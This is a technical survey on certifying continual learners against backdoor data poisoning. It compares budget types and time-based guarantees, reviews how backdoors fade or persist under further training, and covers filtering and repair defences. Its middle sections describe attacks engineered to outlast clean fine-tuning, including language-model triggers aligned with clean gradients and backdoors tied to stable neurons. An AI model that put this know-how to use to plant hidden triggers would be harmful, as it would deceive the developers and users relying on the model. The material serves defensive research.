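# Certified robustness to backdoor poisoning in continual learners

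## Continual learners, backdoors and what a certificate promises

Developers train most machine-learning models once, on a fixed dataset, and then release them. With a continual learner, they keep training the released model on new data for as long as it is in use. Much of that data may come from the open web or from users, so an attacker who can add a few samples to it gets a new chance to corrupt the model in each round of training. The attacker may try to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that has no effect on ordinary inputs but determines the model's output when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

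Many defences filter suspicious data or repair the model, and their designers report how well they worked against known attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size, known or unknown, can change a given prediction. Researchers have mostly proved such results for a single training run on a fixed dataset. Whether the proofs still hold when training never stops depends on exactly how the learner, the attack and the guarantee are defined.

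### A learner that carries its past forward

Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning for Robotics*, write a continual learner as a rule. Leaving out an optional label that says which task the data belongs to, the rule is

$$(w_{t-1},\, D_t,\, M_{t-1}) \;\mapsto\; (w_t,\, M_t).$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $D_t$ for the data that has just arrived, and $M$ for whatever the learner keeps in storage, usually a selection of old samples. Each application of the rule is an update, and some papers call the data for one update a task. The storage has to be much smaller than the full history, since a developer with all the old data could retrain from scratch. Often the developer can't do that, because the old data was deleted, the law forbids keeping it, or retraining costs too much.

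The same rule produced the previous weights $w_{t-1}$ one step earlier. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, unroll this recursion to write the weights as a function of every dataset so far, $w_t = B(D_1, \dots, D_t)$. For poisoning, this is the most important fact about continual learners, because deleting a bad sample from storage does not remove its effect on the weights. That effect may be tiny by now, but a proof has to show that it is tiny.

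Training on new data alone tends to ruin performance on old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *LibContinual* (2025) explains that without the old data, the learner cannot compute its loss (its measure of error) on past tasks, so nothing in training counteracts changes that increase that loss. *SPARS* (2026) still groups methods by the three standard remedies, with an additional group for hybrids.

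A developer can penalise weight change. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the general form:

$$w_t \in \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z \in D_t} \ell(w,z) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert^2_{H_t}.$$

The first term is the average loss on the $n_t$ new samples. The second penalizes moving away from the old weights, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. A very large penalty freezes a weight, while a penalty of zero leaves it free. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known example, sets large penalties for weights that it estimates to be important for earlier tasks. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) trained a small network on five digit tasks in turn and found that the weights changed less under elastic weight consolidation than under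 a method that relies on stored samples. Their measure of average weight change was 3.93 for the former and 9.52 for the latter.

In replay, the learner keeps some old data and trains on it again in later updates. Some versions train a second model to generate imitations of old data. The third remedy gives each task its own parameters, either by adding new network components or by freezing some weights when a task ends. *Progressive neural networks*, an early example, requires each input to be labelled with its task at prediction time. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), replay can need 30–50% more computation, and separate parameters can double the size of the model.

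Knoblauch and colleagues prove that a learner that never forgets must in general solve an NP-hard problem (one with no known efficient algorithm) and keep a perfect memory of the past. They argue that this is why replay tends to beat penalties.

All of these remedies preserve what the model learned in earlier updates, without checking whether it learned from an attacker's data. Replay can reuse one poisoned sample in dozens of updates, and a penalty can keep the weights that carry a backdoor from changing. Many backdoors fade in practice, as Guo, Kumar and Tourani found for three standard attacks, but this does not prove that the next attack will fade too.

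### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose an attacker wants a handwritten-digit classifier to label every digit with a small white square in one corner as a 7. To thousands of ordinary training images, the attacker adds a few that show other digits with the square and the label "7". Training lowers the average loss over all the images, and an easy way to fit the added ones is to learn that the square means 7. Ordinary images lack the square, so this does not affect how the classifier labels them.

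*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated backdoors in a digit classifier and a classifier of US street signs, which mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. The attacker in that study trains the whole network for a customer who has outsourced the job. An attacker who only contributes data has far less power, but *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) showed that poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor. This weaker attacker is the relevant one for a continual learner. In some variants, the attacker cannot choose the labels, and the legitimate trainer labels the poisoned images correctly.

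Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set two conditions for a successful backdoor. Accuracy on clean inputs must stay about where it would have been without the attack, and the attack success rate must be high. This rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. Without the exclusion, a perfect, unpoisoned model would score 10% on ten equally common classes, because it would classify the target class's own inputs correctly. Attack success rates from different papers are only roughly comparable, because some papers don't state the exclusion and the 2017 study of poisoning by data alone also ignored any prediction to which the model gave a probability of 0.85 or less.

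Other poisoning attacks try to make the model worse overall. Hu and Duan study these, which they call availability attacks, but not backdoors. A defender who tracks accuracy on clean held-out data might notice an availability attack but is very unlikely to notice a well-made backdoor, which is designed to leave that accuracy unchanged. Similarly, a proven bound on average loss over clean data limits availability attacks but not backdoors. Triggered inputs rarely occur in clean data, so the average loss can be very low even if the backdoor works every time.

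### What a certificate covers

The useful trick is to treat training and prediction as one function. Write $J(D, x)$ for the label that comes out when a developer trains on dataset $D$ and then shows the model the input $x$. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calls $J$ $(R,\rho)$-robust at $(D,x)$ if

$$J(D', x') = J(D, x)$$

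for every dataset $D'$ within distance $R$ of $D$ and every input $x'$ within distance $\rho$ of $x$. In the typical case $R$ is a number of samples and $\rho$ is a limit on how much the attacker may alter the test image. A certificate is a proof that this holds for a given input. The pair $(R,\rho)$ is the attacker's poisoning budget together with an allowance for the trigger, and the certified radius is the largest budget for which the proof goes through. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. Researchers obtain the proofs by counting votes among many models, by adding noise, or by bounding every set of weights that an attacker could bring about.

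The definition guarantees that the label stays the same, but that label may be wrong to begin with, so certified accuracy also requires it to be correct. A missing certificate may mean that an attack exists, or only that the proof technique is too weak to rule one out.

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input, so a proof that covers only one of these changes leaves a gap. If the defender proves only that poisoning will not alter the label of a clean image of a 3, the attack can still succeed on the 3 with the square, which is a different input. The defender could certify that image too, but would have to know the trigger in advance. If the defender instead proves only that small changes to the image will not alter its label, the proof applies to one particular set of weights. A proof for a model trained on clean data therefore does not cover the poisoned model.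 A proof for the poisoned model is valid, but the attacker may already have reduced the number of images for which such a proof succeeds.

The joint definition is also useful because defenders rarely have the clean dataset, only the data they received. If the distances are symmetric and the attacker stayed within budget, a certificate at the received data and received image also covers the clean dataset and clean image. The model's label is then the one it would have given without an attack.

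The two distances use different units. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, count insertions and removals, so swapping one sample for another counts as 2. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, assume the attacker can only replace samples, and each replacement counts as 1. A certified radius of 10 in Wang and Feizi's units covers only five replacements. Rose and Oprea also divide the attacker's budget more finely, with separate limits on the number of poisoned samples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input.

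The limit on the test input is often tighter than it looks. Rose and Oprea's backdoor experiments on handwritten digits allow a change of 1 in Euclidean distance. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1, and turning a three-by-three square from black to white is a change of $\sqrt{9} = 3$. The limit therefore allows a faint pattern spread over the whole image, but not the square in the example above, let alone a sticker on a stop sign. Certificates that count altered pixels suit such patches better.

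### From certified accuracy to attack success

Papers on attacks report attack success rates, while papers on certificates report certified accuracy, so comparing their results requires a way to relate the two measures. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, comes close to providing one. It reports the attack success rate alongside "robust accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to their original class. An input whose original class differs from the target cannot count towards both.

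Let $N$ be the number of test inputs whose true class is not the target $t$, and let $c$ of them have a correct prediction with a certificate at $(R,\rho)$. Take any attack within that budget. It produces some poisoned dataset $D'$ within distance $R$ and, for each input $x$, a triggered version $x'$ within distance $\rho$. For each of the $c$ inputs the certificate gives $J(D',x') = J(D,x)$, and $J(D,x)$ is the true class, which is not $t$. So the attack fails on at least $c$ inputs, and

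$$\text{attack success rate} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{c}{N}.$$

With 620 of 1,000 such inputs certified, no attack within the budget can succeed on more than 380 of them, or 38%.

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, which counts all 380 remaining inputs as successful attacks even though they are only uncertified. The bound also allows the attacker a separate poisoned dataset for each input, whereas a real attacker must use one dataset for all of them. Certified predictions of a class that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target are also safe from the backdoor, so a defender can add them to $c$.

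The bound is easy to overstate in other respects. Papers usually give certified accuracy over the whole test set, including the target class. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images has ten equal classes and a certified accuracy of 62%. In the worst case, all 1,000 images of the target class are among the 6,200 certified ones. Only 5,200 of the other 9,000 images are then certified, and the bound rises from 38% to about 42%. Extending the bound from 1,000 test inputs to all future inputs of the same kind adds a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. Many certificates are also statistical. Rose and Oprea allow an error probability of 0.001; if that applies to each input separately, we should expect at most one false certificate per thousand inputs on average.

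### One update a week, two poisoned samples

The running example is a model that is updated once a week, with an attacker who can insert at most two poisoned samples into each week's data. This limit is a per-update budget. Researchers also limit attackers in other ways, and a certificate stated for one type of limit may not cover an attack measured by another.

A total budget caps the number of poisoned samples over the whole history and is the usual choice for a single training run. Hu and Duan instead cap the number of poisoned updates. They call an attack infrequent if that number stays below some constant however long training lasts, and frequent if it grows in proportion to the number of updates. They separately limit how much the data in each poisoned update can change, measured as an average squared distance, so their budget does not translate directly into a count of samples.

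Wang and Feizi limit when and for how long an attacker can poison the data, rather than how many samples the attacker can poison. They argue that a limit on the number gives little protection when an attacker can always post more content or open more accounts, whereas no attacker can upload something in the past. They define an attack's earliness as the number of periods from its first poisoned sample to the end of data collection, and its duration as the number of periods from its first poisoned sample to its last, counting both ends. Within limits on earliness and duration, the attacker can poison any number of samples. The scheme relies on honest timestamps, which the attacker cannot set directly, though Wang and Feizi allow for an attacker who blocks a genuine upload and restores it later.

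Suppose it is now week 40, and the attacker inserted two samples in each of weeks 31, 32 and 36.

| Budget type | What it limits | Value for this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Poisoned samples over the whole history | 6 |
| Per update | Poisoned samples in any one week | 2 |
| Poisoned updates | Weeks with any poison | 3 |
| Time span: earliness | Weeks from first poison to now | 10 |
| Time span: duration | Weeks from first poison to last | 6 |

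The weekly limit of two doesn't restrict any of the other rows. The total can reach $2T$ after $T$ weeks, or 104 in a year, and the attack can start when the stream starts and last as long as it does. An attacker who uses the whole allowance is "frequent" in Hu and Duan's terms.

### Three promises over time

In a continual learner, the dataset $D$ becomes a sequence, so the function to certify is $J_t(D_1,\dots,D_t;\,x)$, the label the model gives $x$ after update $t$. Guarantees can then differ in how they cover time.

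The narrowest guarantee covers only one version of the model. In week 40, the defender proves that no poisoning of weeks 1 to 40 within the budget, combined with a small enough trigger, changes what version 40 predicts for $x$. The proof does not cover version 41 or version 39, which may have been in use while the attacker was active.

A guarantee for every version up to $T$ requires the prediction to hold at $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$. Certifying each version separately achieves this, but only for inputs that are certified at every version. If versions 39 and 40 each have certificates for 62% of the non-target inputs, the overlap could be as small as 24%. Attack success is still at most 38% on either version alone, but the attacker could succeed at least once over the two weeks on as many as 76% of these inputs. For statistical certificates, the error probabilities also add up. With an error probability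 of 0.001 per version, the chance of at least one error over a year of weekly versions could be as much as 5.2%.

It also matters whether the attacker is static, fixing all the poisoned data before training starts, or adaptive, choosing each week's poison after seeing the current model. If training is deterministic and the clean data does not depend on the model, a proof that covers every sequence within the budget also covers the adaptive attacker's sequence. This argument fails when training is random, because the attacker can react to the random outcomes.

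The weakest guarantee concerns the long run. Hu and Duan measure success this way: they add up the current weights' expected loss over all tasks so far, subtract the loss of the best possible weights, and ask whether this excess converges as updates accumulate. Wang and Feizi also pool over time, but they pool certificates. Their benchmark uses news headlines from 71 months and tests each month from the 37th onwards with a model built only from earlier months. The score is the share of all 91,329 test headlines that come with a certificate. If the 35 test months were equally large, a score of 80% would be compatible with seven months that had no certified predictions.

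An average is a reasonable target for availability attacks, whose damage is spread over many predictions, but a poor one for backdoors, because the attacker decides when to show the trigger. An average attack success rate of 2% over fifty weeks could mean that the trigger always works during one of those weeks.

Suppose a proof tolerates 20 inserted samples across all the data the model has learned from. In the running example, where the attacker can insert two samples a week, even the single-version guarantee covers version 10 but not version 11. If the defender restarted the count every week, treating the current weights as fixed and comparing only the two new samples with the limit of 20, the count would leave out earlier poisoning. The weights at the start of week 11 depend on the data from weeks 1 to 10, which may have included up to 20 poisoned samples.

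## What happens to a backdoor when training continues

Suppose an attacker plants a working backdoor in week 5 and every later week brings only clean data. The trigger may no longer work by week 40, because nothing in the clean data maintains the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. As training adjusts the weights to the new data, catastrophic forgetting can erase that link unless the developer's remedies against forgetting preserve it.

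A model with a single weight is enough to show both forces. Let $w^*$ be the best value for clean data, and suppose the clean loss is $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2$, so that $a$ measures how much clean performance suffers when the weight is off. A poisoned update has moved the weight away from $w^*$. Each later update minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on weight change, $\tfrac{h}{2}(w-w_{t-1})^2$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

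$$w_t - w^* = \frac{h}{a+h}\,\bigl(w_{t-1}-w^*\bigr).$$

Without a penalty ($h=0$), one fully trained update removes the whole displacement. With $h=9a$, each update removes a tenth of the remaining displacement, and about 21% is left after fifteen updates. If $a=0$, the clean loss is the same for every value of the weight, and the displacement is permanent. Real networks have millions of interacting weights, so this calculation proves nothing about them, but it suggests that a lasting backdoor would lie where the clean loss is nearly flat.

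### Fading under plain fine-tuning

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, measured how long backdoors last under fine-tuning (training a model a little further on fresh data) with no penalty and no replay. They first trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on half the training images of either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), then updated it 15 times. To simulate data that changes over time, they rotated the digits by another 4 degrees at each update, or shifted the hue of the photographs. Without updates, a model's accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

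The attacker in this study poisons 10% of one training set, either the initial one or the first update's, and then stops. For the initial digit model, this means about 3,000 images. Li and colleagues tested three triggers: the small patch from the BadNets attack, a faint pattern blended into the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. When planted in the initial model, each backdoor worked on at least 99% of triggered inputs. All three then weakened on both datasets with further clean updates, while accuracy on clean images held steady.

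Backdoors planted during initial training usually outlasted those planted during an update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted subtle ones. Backdoors faded faster when the data shifted more. Raising the share of poisoned data from a low level made them last longer, but beyond some point it reduced how long they lasted, eventually to zero. Li and colleagues did not expect this decline.

The learning rate (the size of each training step) also had a strong effect. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 removed every backdoor within one update, but it cut clean accuracy from 99% to 91% on the digits and from 92% to 60% on the photographs. A schedule that climbs to 0.5 and returns to zero within each update removed the backdoor just as fast in most cases and kept accuracy at 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. This looks like a defence that sacrifices little accuracy, but Li and colleagues count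 a backdoor as removed once its attack success rate is no longer above 50%, so the backdoor may still work on 45% of triggered inputs.

They also prove a result about forgetting. It assumes strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have a single lowest point. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data is poisoned, the distance between the poisoned optimum $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ and the clean optimum $\theta^*$ satisfies

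$$\lVert \theta_{\text{mix}}-\theta^*\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\,\lVert\nabla L_p(\theta^*)\rVert}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b},$$

where $L_p$ is the average loss on poisoned samples, $\nabla L_p(\theta^*)$ is its slope at the clean optimum, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are lower bounds on the curvature of the poisoned and clean losses. Enough fine-tuning on clean data then brings the weights as close to $\theta^*$ as the developer likes, because a bowl has only one bottom and training ends there wherever it began. In the one-weight model, this is the case in which $a$ is positive and there is no penalty.

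The theorem holds for any attack that fits its assumptions, but neural networks don't fit them, because their loss has many low points and the one training reaches depends on where it starts. The theorem also covers only fresh data from the original distribution, without the drift in the experiments. It predicts that more poison always takes longer to remove, contrary to what Li and colleagues measured.

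The other main evidence for fading comes from Guo and colleagues. They trained ResNet18, a larger image network, on SplitCIFAR10, which divides CIFAR10 into five tasks of two classes each. To limit forgetting, they used Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes in the model's outputs for old tasks. They planted three standard backdoors in the first task: BadNets; a trigger that varies from image to image; and a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. For each attack, heat maps showed that the trigger influenced the output most at first, and the model labelled a triggered dog as a cat. After two or three more tasks, the dog's face influenced the output most, and the model labelled the image as a dog again.

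Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors do not persist, but their own averages support this less clearly. In the same setting, the three attacks had average success rates of 75%, 74% and 73%. If those averages cover all five tasks, each attack must have averaged at least 66% over the other four, even if it succeeded every time on the first. The success rates did fall significantly as training went on, but a defender could hardly treat a backdoor as gone when it still works on a large share of triggered inputs after several updates.

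### Backdoors designed to last

Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of a network that change little during later training. After the first SplitCIFAR10 task, they selected 200 neurons that were important for that task and 200 at random, and tracked both groups through four more tasks. The important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. Different tasks mostly relied on different neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two tasks. The important neurons roughly correspond to the flat directions in the one-weight model, since training on later tasks does little to move them. When Guo and colleagues tied a backdoor to such neurons, it survived all five tasks. The same backdoor tied to random neurons failed from the second task on.

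Two attacks build on this idea of stability. In the "blind" attack, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss, which the developer runs at every update. The attacker never sees the data. In the "latent" attack, the attacker controls training for one task, and training before and after it is clean. Both attacks give the attacker more power than someone who only contributes samples. They apply when a developer downloads training code or a partly trained model from an untrustworthy source, and a limit on the number of poisoned samples doesn't cover them.

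The tests covered six continual learners, two networks and three datasets, with four or nine tasks after the first. The poison was a small patch on 5% of the first task's images. The latent attack succeeded on about 90% of triggered inputs on average, and on 82% in the combination of learner, network and data where it did worst. The blind attack's success rate ranged from 85% to 99%. On SplitCIFAR10 with Learning without Forgetting, the standard attacks averaged about 74%, while the two new attacks averaged 92% and 90%.

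These backdoors also fade, but slowly. With elastic weight consolidation on two digit-classification benchmarks, the latent attack's success rate fell by up to about two percentage points per task. In a test on text, Guo and colleagues put a two-word trigger into the first of ten tasks, each of which involved sorting newsgroup posts into two topics. Attack success averaged 93.4% and was lowest after the last task, at 85%. Ten tasks are too few to tell whether the decline would have continued.

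An attacker who can only supply data may also be able to plant a durable backdoor. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) studies learners that keep a large pretrained image network fixed and train only a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, that steer it. Such learners remember well without storing old data, which makes them attractive when the data comes from many private suppliers. In the attack, one malicious supplier provides the images for a single class but cannot mislabel them or see the victim's model. To make the trigger last, the attacker designs it to work throughout a simulation of a learner that keeps training on new data.

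Nguyen and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% against six learners of this type. That is the best case for the attacker, and learners with a fixed core leave less for new training to overwrite than ordinary networks do. But the attacker's assumed access is close to that in the running example, where the attacker can only add samples. The attack also matters for certificates because its trigger is a change of limited size spread over the image, which a bound on the test input can cover.

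### Poison in one update, damage in another

In a continual learner, a backdoor can also affect inputs unrelated to the poisoned update. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 11 learners of all three kinds (penalties, replay and separate parameters). Their main benchmark has ten tasks, each containing the same digits with the pixels shuffled differently. They poisoned only the first task or only the last, then tested the trigger on all ten. The attack succeeds if the learner gives any wrong label, so they report accuracy on triggered inputs, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

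At a poison rate of 5%, accuracy on triggered inputs from the poisoned task fell to almost zero for every learner that Zhong and colleagues tested without task labels. In a learner that replays generated images, poisoning the first task also brought accuracy on triggered inputs close to zero for all nine later tasks. Poisoning the last task instead reduced accuracy on the earlier tasks by only about 30%. They suggest that a model that learned a task before the poison arrived still relies on the ordinary features, which compete with the trigger.

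The attack worked even with very little poisoned data. When 0.1% of the first task's images were poisoned (60 of 60,000, or 0.01% of everything the model saw), elastic weight consolidation ended the ten tasks with an average accuracy of 14.48% on triggered inputs, about 80% below its level without an attack. Spreading the poison over time also helped the attacker. Poisoning 1% of each of three tasks did about as much damage as, or more than, poisoning 5% of one task.

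Generated replay can carry a backdoor trigger into later tasks. In a variant where the first task contained only zeros and ones, Zhong and colleagues poisoned that task and examined the images the generator produced during the third. The trigger appeared in them, even on twos and threes, which came from a clean task. A developer who deletes every poisoned original would therefore still be training on new copies of the trigger.

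The effects were weaker on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners forgot so much on these datasets that they also forgot the backdoor, and they expect better learners to be more vulnerable. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Backward effects can be much stronger than in these experiments. Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, poisoned 1% of the last of five tasks and tested a nearly invisible trigger on the first. The tasks used digits rotated by a different angle each time. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy on the first task was 88% without an attack and 10% on triggered images after the attack. With generative replay, it was 95% and 11%. Rotated digits resemble each other far more than shuffled ones, which probably explains part of the difference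 from Zhong and colleagues' result. Against generative replay, Umer and Polikar also made the poisoned samples from the first task's images.

This study included no training after the poisoning, so it provides no evidence on how long the backdoor would last. It does show that a defender cannot certify a prediction about an old task by checking only the updates that carried data for that task, because poison in an unrelated later update can change the prediction.

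### Language models under clean fine-tuning

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who tampers with a language model before releasing it publicly and has no influence afterwards. Users then download the model and fine-tune it on clean data. The backdoor makes the model refuse when the trigger follows a request to judge whether a text is positive or negative.

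Cui and colleagues fine-tuned each model in two rounds. The first used clean examples of the same sentiment task, which is the obvious way to try to remove a backdoor. The second used programming and mathematics problems, with some clean sentiment examples replayed. The table shows attack success in per cent at release and after each round.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
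|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100 / 70 / under 30 | 87 / 4 / 2 | 46 / 0 / 0 |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100 / 91 / 15 | 100 / 77 / 29 | 100 / 4 / 17 |
| Direct editing of the weights | 69 / 48 / 51 | 49 / 53 / 55 | 53 / 54 / 52 |
| Trigger optimised to last | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Fine-tuning seems to remove the backdoor in the first two attacks, at least in the larger models. Clean training barely affected the last attack, which differs from the second mainly in what the attacker optimised the trigger for. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests that each was measured on about a hundred test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

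The principle behind the durable trigger is to make clean training work for the attacker. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of the clean loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $g_b$ for the gradient of the backdoor's loss. A small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_b^{\top} g_c .$$

If the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions, each clean step slightly strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured this similarity as a cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It was 0.60 for their trigger and 0.20 for the fixed trigger. The fixed trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the first round.

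This explanation is incomplete. A cosine of 0.20 is still positive, so by the formula alone, clean training should also reinforce the fixed trigger, only less. Cui and colleagues also prove a bound on the backdoor's loss after fine-tuning, but it contains a term that grows with the square of the total weight change. Over long training, that term can outweigh the benefit of alignment, so the attacker has no proof of lasting success either. The experiments are better evidence, but they cover only two rounds on fairly small models.

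### Penalties against replay

Guo and colleagues' latent attack succeeded about equally often against penalty and replay learners, even though penalties hold weights in place and replay lets them move more. On ResNet18, they report average success rates of 90.8% for their penalty group and 89.4% for replay, and on a smaller network the averages were 90.6% and 90.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they let the attack use a larger share of the stable neurons against replay learners to make up for the greater movement of the weights.

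Their results over time point slightly the other way. On the digit benchmarks, attack success fell by an average of up to 2 points per task on one and 1.4 on the other under elastic weight consolidation, and by at most 0.8 on both under A-GEM, which stores old samples. The comparison covers only one learner of each kind, and the differences are small.

Protecting a model against forgetting an old task can also preserve a backdoor. Cui and colleagues repeated the second round of fine-tuning of the 1.5-billion-weight model without replaying any sentiment examples. The durable backdoor then succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 100% with replay or with part of the network frozen instead. The replayed examples were clean, so a developer can preserve a backdoor without storing any poisoned samples. Sentiment accuracy was also lowest without replay, at 81%, compared with 88% with replay and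 95% with freezing.

Giving each task separate parameters may limit a backdoor's spread between tasks. When Zhong and colleagues supplied the task label with each test input, four of the five learners they show still suffered badly from the trigger on other tasks. The exception was XdG, which switches on a different random subset of neurons for each task, with little overlap between subsets. XdG still doesn't protect the task that the attacker poisoned, and Guo and colleagues' latent attack against it worked on at least 82% of triggered inputs.

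### Why fading does not give a bound

Measurements of how fast standard backdoors decay come from attacks that weren't designed to last, but a certificate also has to cover attackers who know that backdoors fade and plan for it. If an attacker chooses the trigger or its place in the network for durability, the average decay rate of other backdoors is irrelevant. The experiments were also short. The longest ran for 15 updates, or less than four months in the running example.

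The attacker in the running example also makes repeated attempts. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor stays intact if the attacker poisons a large enough share of every update. Poisoning two or five updates instead of one usually made it last longer after the poisoning stopped, though not for every attack and dataset.

The one-weight model shows what a defender would have to prove. Suppose each poisoned sample pushes the weight by the same amount, and each update keeps a fraction $r$ of the old displacement. With two poisoned samples a week, the total displacement never exceeds the effect of

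$$2\,(1+r+r^2+\cdots)=\frac{2}{1-r}$$

fresh samples. For $r=0.9$ this is 20, however many years the attack goes on. A model that could tolerate the effect of 20 fresh samples would then be safe at every update, whereas counting samples over the whole history runs out after ten weeks. But for $r=1$ the effect grows by two samples every week without limit. The relevant $r$ is the largest one in any direction that the attacker can push the weights, and the stable neurons in Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that in real networks it can be close to 1.

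Even if a defender knew the trigger, testing it after an update would not show whether the backdoor was gone for good. In the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the trigger optimised for release fell to a 4% success rate after the first round of clean fine-tuning, then rose to 17% after a second clean round.

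## Filtering and repair defences under repeated updates

A defender who cannot wait for a backdoor to fade can try to keep poisoned samples out of training, weaken their effect during training, or repair the model afterwards. Most of these defences have no certificates, but they usually reduce accuracy only slightly, and developers can apply them to language models with billions of weights, for which no certificate yet works.

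### What the defences inspect

Many defences look for poisoned samples by examining the model's features, the numbers a network computes from an input just before its final classification step. If an attacker has labelled triggered images as 7s, their features may form a separate group within that class. Activation clustering groups the samples in each class by their features and looks for such a group. SPECTRE estimates the centre and spread of the clean features with a method that a minority of outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the features so that clean ones vary equally in every direction, and removes the samples that stand out most.

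Sometimes many contributors keep their own data and send the developer only proposed weight changes. Multi-Krum keeps the proposals that are close to most of their neighbours. Robust federated aggregation replaces the average of all proposals with a geometric median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values. Other methods limit the size of each proposal and add noise.

A developer who has only the finished model can search it for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a change to the input that makes the model classify images of other classes as a single target class. With a continual learner, the developer can also compare the model's behaviour from one task to the next.

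Repair usually means further training on clean data, sometimes after removing suspicious neurons. It doesn't require the developer to know which samples are poisoned, whereas certified unlearning bounds the remaining influence of samples the developer has already identified. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the attack. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested two forms of repair on learners for which 5% of the training data in every task was poisoned. On CIFAR-100, after plain fine-tuning, the latent attack of Guo and colleagues succeeded only 1.5% of the time, but BadNets still succeeded 34% of the time. On CIFAR-10, after a variant of fine-tuning that favours flat regions of the loss, the success rate was 10% for BadNets and 68% for the latent attack. Each figure comes from a single training run.

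### Backdoor leakage

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* that filters which work well in one round of training can fail over thousands of rounds. In each round of federated learning, a central server sends a model to some of its many clients, which train it on their own data and send back only the changes for the server to combine. Wang and colleagues distinguish this setting from continual learning because their model has to do well only on current data, not on old tasks. But each round starts from the previous weights, so poison can build up as it can in continual learning.

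In the experiments, the server picked 50 clients per round, and 3% of the clients were malicious. Each malicious client held ten triggered images with the wrong label. After 12,000 rounds on handwritten digits, the attack success rate approached 100% against every existing defence tested. On three harder image datasets, it approached about 100%, 85% and 70%.

Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. A filter removes most of the poison in each round, so the model learns the backdoor more slowly than its main task. Some poison still gets through, and over enough rounds the model learns the backdoor from it. Every round also included clean data, so the fading described in the previous section was too weak to stop the rise.

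Suppose an attacker sends 40 poisoned samples per update, and a filter catches 95% of them. On average, two get through. If the filter catches a fraction $q$ of $m$ samples per update, the expected number that the model has trained on after $T$ updates is

$$(1-q)\,m\,T = 0.05 \times 40 \times 50 = 100$$

for $T=50$. A model that can tolerate 20 poisoned samples in total reaches its limit after ten updates, as in the running example. With a filter that catches 99%, it reaches the limit after 50. A better filter buys time, but as long as $q$ stays below 1, the total has no upper limit.

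If the filter misses each of 40 poisoned samples independently with probability 5%, two get through per update on average, but more than two get through in about 32% of updates. A certificate for at most two poisoned samples per update would not cover those updates. The 95% detection rate also comes from tests on particular poison. If the attacker finds samples that the filter always misses, all 40 get through each time, or 2,000 after 50 updates.

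One of the failed defences, CRFL, comes with a certificate. In the digit experiments with 15% malicious clients, the attack succeeded against it 99% of the time. CRFL's proof covers only attacks within a stated budget, so this result does not contradict it. An attacker who controls 15% of the clients in every round presumably far exceeds that budget.

### Restarting to stop the leak

Wang and colleagues' remedy, shadow learning, uses two models. The server trains the main model on data from all clients without any defence, so this model becomes accurate but also learns the backdoor. The server trains the shadow model from scratch on filtered data and stops early. A successful backdoor always produces the attacker's target class, so the server accepts the main model's prediction if it is any other class. If the main model predicts the target class, the server uses the shadow model's prediction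 instead.

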